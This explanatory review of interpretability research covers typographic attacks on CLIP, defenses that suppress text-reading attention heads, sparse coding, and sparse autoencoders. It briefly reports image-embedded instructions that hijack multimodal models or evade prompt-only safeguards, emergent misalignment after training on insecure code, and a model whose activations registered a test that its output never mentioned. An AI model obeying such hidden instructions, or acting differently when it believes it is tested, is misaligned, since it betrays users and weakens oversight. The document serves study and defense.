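| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | 8.3% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | 8.4% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% | 7.0% |

The team chose words they expected to work, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. They found "shark" by searching through class names and the other three by looking at neurons. For example, one neuron responded both to waste containers and to the word "trash", which suggested that the word could substitute for the object, and the attack confirmed this. But a written word changes activations throughout the network, so the test doesn't show how much that neuron contributed.

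Many later models have the same weakness. *SCAM* (2025) tested models on photographs of real objects with a misleading word in view. OpenAI's CLIP model ViT-L-14 got 99% right without the words and 40% with them. Models of the same design trained on other data scored 58% to 75% with the words, so the training data seem to matter a lot. Three versions of SigLIP, a similar model from Google, did better, at 84% to 87%. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on attacks on household robots, accuracy fell by an average of 26% across the 99 models in the SCAM tests. Those tests date from April 2025 and don't cover the frontier models of late 2026.

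Models that write answers about an image are vulnerable to instructions written in the image, as well as to false labels. *QuISE* (2026) describes attacks in which such instructions can replace the user's task or get a harmful request past safeguards that check only the typed prompt.

### Defenses that use CLIP's internals

Newer CLIP models are mostly vision transformers, which cut an image into patches. Units called attention heads pass information from the patches to a summary called the class token, which CLIP compares with the captions. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used this structure to build a defense called Dyslexify. They first tested how well a simple classifier could identify the object and the written word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

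They then measured the share of each head's attention to the patches that fell on patches with text, and ranked the heads by it. Working down the ranking, they switched off each head's effect on the class token if this improved accuracy on attacked images, and stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by a full percentage point. They never had to switch off more than about a tenth of the heads. On one CLIP model, accuracy on one set of attacked photographs rose from 54.4% to 71.0%, while accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 79.8% to 79.5%. In a model for diagnosing skin lesions, added words had cut accuracy by up to 22%, and the defense recovered up to 19.3%.

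Hufe and colleagues also increased and decreased the heads' attention to the patches, and the attacks grew stronger and weaker accordingly. This is direct causal evidence, but it concerns attention heads in transformers. Goh's team had studied neurons in an older type of network, so the result doesn't confirm the role of any particular multimodal neuron. It does suggest that written words reach CLIP's summary of an image by a fairly separate route, since blocking that route barely affects object recognition.

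In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the text-reading heads without class labels. They split each head's output into sparse latents and looked for heads whose latents respond to images with little in common except text. One version of their defense always suppresses these heads. An adaptive version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large for an image without text. They compared both with Dyslexify on five CLIP models, using clean photographs and three sets of attacked ones:

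| Average accuracy | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Always suppress | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

On the largest model, permanent suppression lowered clean accuracy by as much as 2.9 percentage points, more than the average loss. The adaptive version reduced this loss to 0.4 points.

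Both defenses protect the class token, but many models that answer questions about images use the patches directly, so the written word can still affect their answers. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore set the entire output of the text-reading heads to zero in several such models. The models then answered more questions correctly under attack. But a model may need the same heads when the user wants it to read a sign or a label.

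## Splitting activations into sparse features

The studies of InceptionV1 and CLIP mostly analyzed single neurons. Goh had tried another approach in 2016, in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, a post on his website. He argued that the individual numbers in a network's activation vector mean little by themselves, and that the vector as a whole encodes something simpler, much like a short list of tags. OpenAI's 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders cites this post as earlier work on finding features.

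### The thought-vector post

Goh studied networks with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the input into one vector, which Geoffrey Hinton had named the "thought vector", and the decoder turns that vector into an output. Researchers already knew that some directions in the space of these vectors had a meaning. For example, averaging the vectors of a few smiling faces gave a "smile vector", and adding it to another face's vector made the decoder draw a smile.

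Goh's conjecture was that the whole vector is a sum of such directions, which he called atoms:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, with at most k of the numbers aᵢ different from zero

Here, in the notation of sparse coding, x is the activation vector, each dᵢ is an atom and aᵢ is its strength. A sum alone doesn't determine its parts, since 5 could be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. If the atoms are at right angles to each other, a dot product with each atom recovers its strength, but a vector of m numbers has room for only m such atoms. Goh pointed out that a vector can hold far more atoms if only a few occur at once, which is the idea behind superposition.

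To find the atoms, he ran a method called k-SVD on a large set of activation vectors. It starts from a rough dictionary of atoms and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the atoms fixed and describe each vector with them. Pick the atom that best matches the vector, subtract its contribution, pick the atom that best matches what remains, and continue up to k atoms, readjusting all the strengths along the way.
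2. Keep the choice of atoms fixed and improve the atoms one by one. For each atom, take the vectors that use it, subtract what the other atoms contribute, and replace the atom with the direction that best fits the remainders.

The method needs no labels and no change to the network. It produced atoms for lighting, head angle, sunglasses and facial hair when applied to a network trained on faces.

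Goh also applied the method to NeuralTalk2, which writes captions for photographs. The system had captioned a picture of a keyboard and some Lego figures "a group of four different types of computer equipment". When he split the thought vector, he found an atom for keyboards and one for skateboarders. The encoder had apparently detected the figures but mistaken them for skateboarders, and the decoder had left them out of the caption. Goh thought the decoder resisted unfamiliar combinations. When he combined an atom for statues with one for snowboarding, the caption described a statue of a man riding a horse.

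The post shows selected examples and doesn't measure how many atoms have a clear meaning. One atom that seemed to count to four also turned airplanes into knives, and Goh wrote that he didn't understand why. He also asked whether sparse coding was the true structure of the data or only an approximation.

Other researchers took up the method. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) applied sparse coding to sentence vectors. *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (2025) presents a heavily optimized version of k-SVD for image models.

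### Automatic explanations of neurons

Researchers still have to work out what each atom or neuron means, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Goh was the sixth of ten authors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, GPT-4 first reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation is scored on how well the predictions match the real ones.

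The team scored explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, an older language model, and most did badly. OpenAI said in its summary of the work that GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, even by the team's most generous measure. Goh had suggested training language models with a sparse activation function, and the team got better scores from models with different activation functions.

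A high score could also be misleading. One neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" scored well because it covered every case in which the neuron fired and the method penalized false positives only lightly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even among the explanations GPT-4 was most confident about. It also found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented.

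Many researchers concluded that the individual neuron was the wrong unit to study. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons aren't a natural unit for human understanding because so many are polysemantic. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* used automatic scoring to compare neurons, learned sparse directions and two standard statistical methods, and the sparse directions scored highest.

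### How OpenAI's sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary much as k-SVD does, but it replaces the search for the right atoms with a single matrix multiplication, which makes it practical for billions of tokens. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on activations from the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The residual stream is a list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

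The encoder turns an activation vector x into latents z, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, b is a learned offset, and training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

The cat, car and teapot directions from the superposition example can serve as the dictionary. If the encoder uses the same directions and b is zero, the input (1, 1.74) scores about 2 for cat and −1 each for car and teapot. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the cat latent, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.5, 0.87) = (1, 1.74).

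Goh suggested TopK and contributed "intuitions" about TopK, dead latents and optimization, according to the paper's contributions list. He isn't among the authors marked as primary or core contributors. Leo Gao ran most of the scaling and architecture experiments. TopK comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. It allows at most k active entries per vector, the same kind of limit Goh used in his 2016 post.

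Earlier SAEs encouraged sparsity with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the latents' sizes to the error. The penalty switches weak latents off, but it also shrinks the ones that stay on. Suppose a single latent z has to reproduce a positive number x. Training then minimizes

(x − z)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope of the loss is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, the best z is 0. With x = 3 and λ = 1, the best z is 2.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, while the correct answer of 3 gives a loss of 3. With λ = 1, every active latent in this simple case is therefore too low by 0.5.

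TopK needs no penalty, so it avoids this bias. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by holding the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. The values tended to rise in SAEs with the L1 penalty but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in error between the two types, so shrinkage can't be the only reason TopK did better.

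### Dead latents

A latent that never makes the top k receives no training signal from the reconstruction error, so it can stay inactive permanently. The team called a latent dead if it hadn't activated in 10 million tokens. In tests on GPT-2 small without any measures to prevent this, up to 90% of latents died.

They found two fixes that worked well together. One is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. The other is an extra term in the training loss. After the SAE has rebuilt x, some error e = x − x̂ remains. The extra term trains the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, to rebuild e, which moves them towards whatever the active latents miss. This increases computation by about 10%.

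In the largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% of latents were dead. The 90% figure comes from a much smaller model, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the improvement on GPT-4.

### What more latents buy

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results. It predicts the normalized error L, where 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, from the number of latents n and the number of active ones k:

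L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

More latents reduce only the first term. The second is a floor that depends on k. For k = 128, the formula gives:

| Latents | Reducible error | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1.05 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Each doubling of the number of latents removes about 14% of the reducible error, so 128 times as many latents cut the reducible error by about two thirds and the total error by less than a third. These predictions assume that training runs until the error stops falling, and the team didn't have enough computing power to train the largest SAE that long.

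They hadn't expected a floor on the error, because a large enough SAE can in principle copy any vector. They guess that activations contain some parts with little structure, perhaps even pure noise, which an SAE learns very slowly. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

### Four tests of quality

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features. With an unlimited dictionary and k = 1, an SAE could assign one latent to every possible vector and reconstruct each one perfectly without finding any structure. The team therefore used four other tests.

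**Known features.** Goh and his coauthors chose 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a text's language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. Latents predicted the answers better than single coordinates of the residual stream did, and TopK generally did better than the older design.

A program described each latent as a pattern of tokens with wildcards, and the team checked how many of the latent's activations the pattern caught and how many false positives it produced. The patterns caught over 1.5 times the share of activations for TopK that they did for the older design, with slightly more false positives. But such patterns can describe only simple features. When the team ran GPT-2 with the patterns' predictions in place of the real latents, it did better than a model that predicts each token only from the one before, but it lost most of what the SAE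 had captured.

**Narrow effects.** If a latent stands for one feature, removing it should change only a few of the model's predictions. The team measured the share of output scores affected, on a scale where 100% means all of them changed equally and close to 0% means only one changed. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10% to 14% of the scores, compared with 60% for removing a coordinate of the residual stream.

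**Effect on the language model.** The team replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Researchers usually report this damage relative to the damage from setting all the activations to zero. By that measure, the largest SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But zeroing the activations harms the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. In a hypothetical case where the normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, an SAE that raises it to 2.18 also scores 98.2%.

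Gao and colleagues preferred to calculate how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch. It would take 10% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4. In a comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Gao wrote that the comparison with zeros gives "misleadingly big numbers". Bushnaq added that studying circuits requires using SAEs at several layers at once, which could lower performance further.

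More latents generally improved the results on all four tests. Raising k made the token patterns worse but helped with known features and narrow effects, until k reached 512, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

Some latents were clearly useful. Forcing a profanity latent in GPT-2 to negative values made the model swear much less, and some GPT-4 latents responded to the same concept in several languages. But when the researchers sampled activations at random, they found that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still didn't have a single clear meaning. They hoped better techniques and larger SAEs would solve this.

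### Later evidence on sparse autoencoders

TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. BatchTopK, a variant from 2024, fixes only the average number per token. For a batch of 100 tokens with k = 32, it keeps the 3,200 largest latent activations across the batch, so some tokens get more than others.

Improvements of this kind don't always make SAEs more useful. SAEBench, a set of eight tests from 2025, found that gains in sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably improve performance on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, reconstructed activations slightly less accurately but separated features much better. Researchers have also trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that common summary scores often don't show whether an SAE has captured anything the model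 learned.

SAEs have had particular trouble beating simple probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect a known property. In a 2025 comparison on more than 100 datasets, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that SAE latents sometimes did better than ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods didn't consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result that year when it tried to detect harmful requests, and gave SAEs a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team described a wider shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems.

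Unlike a probe, an SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for. In 2025, OpenAI used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated situations. The researchers compared latents before and after the training and found that some linked to toxic or sarcastic characters had become more active. Raising the activation of the main latent made a normal model misbehave, and lowering it made a misaligned model behave better. This is good causal evidence that an SAE can find something important that nobody had labeled, and other researchers partly reproduced the result in two smaller open models.

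Goh's question about whether sparse coding is the true structure is still open. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point to evidence that some features form hierarchies or need several dimensions, which a flat list of directions doesn't describe well. Their alternative uses matching pursuit, the family of methods Goh used in 2016 to choose atoms one at a time.

Another alternative uses text instead of a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention one.

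### The return to neurons in 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job.

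He also now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both contain. He explains much of what looks polysemantic as a neuron growing from one meaning into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata traces this idea to a little-noticed passage in the 2021 paper on multimodal neurons that Goh led.

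Other groups have found support for using neurons as units of analysis with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

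In Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, passages where a neuron fires could be told apart from random text with 95% accuracy. That is much better than the 2023 result, although the test is fairly easy. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

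inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron is easy to read, explaining one prediction of a large model could therefore mean reading hundreds of thousands of them.

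Other critics doubt the larger claim. According to an October 2026 report by the news site Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the top models.

Neurons have the practical advantage of needing no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model's behavior through its neurons works about as well as using trained methods. Neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples at detecting harmful text, a task where SAEs had also struggled.

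Even if individual neurons were readable, SAEs could still be useful on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs more compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. OpenAI trained its SAEs on the residual stream, where, compared with SAE latents, single coordinates were worse at recognizing known features and had much broader effects.
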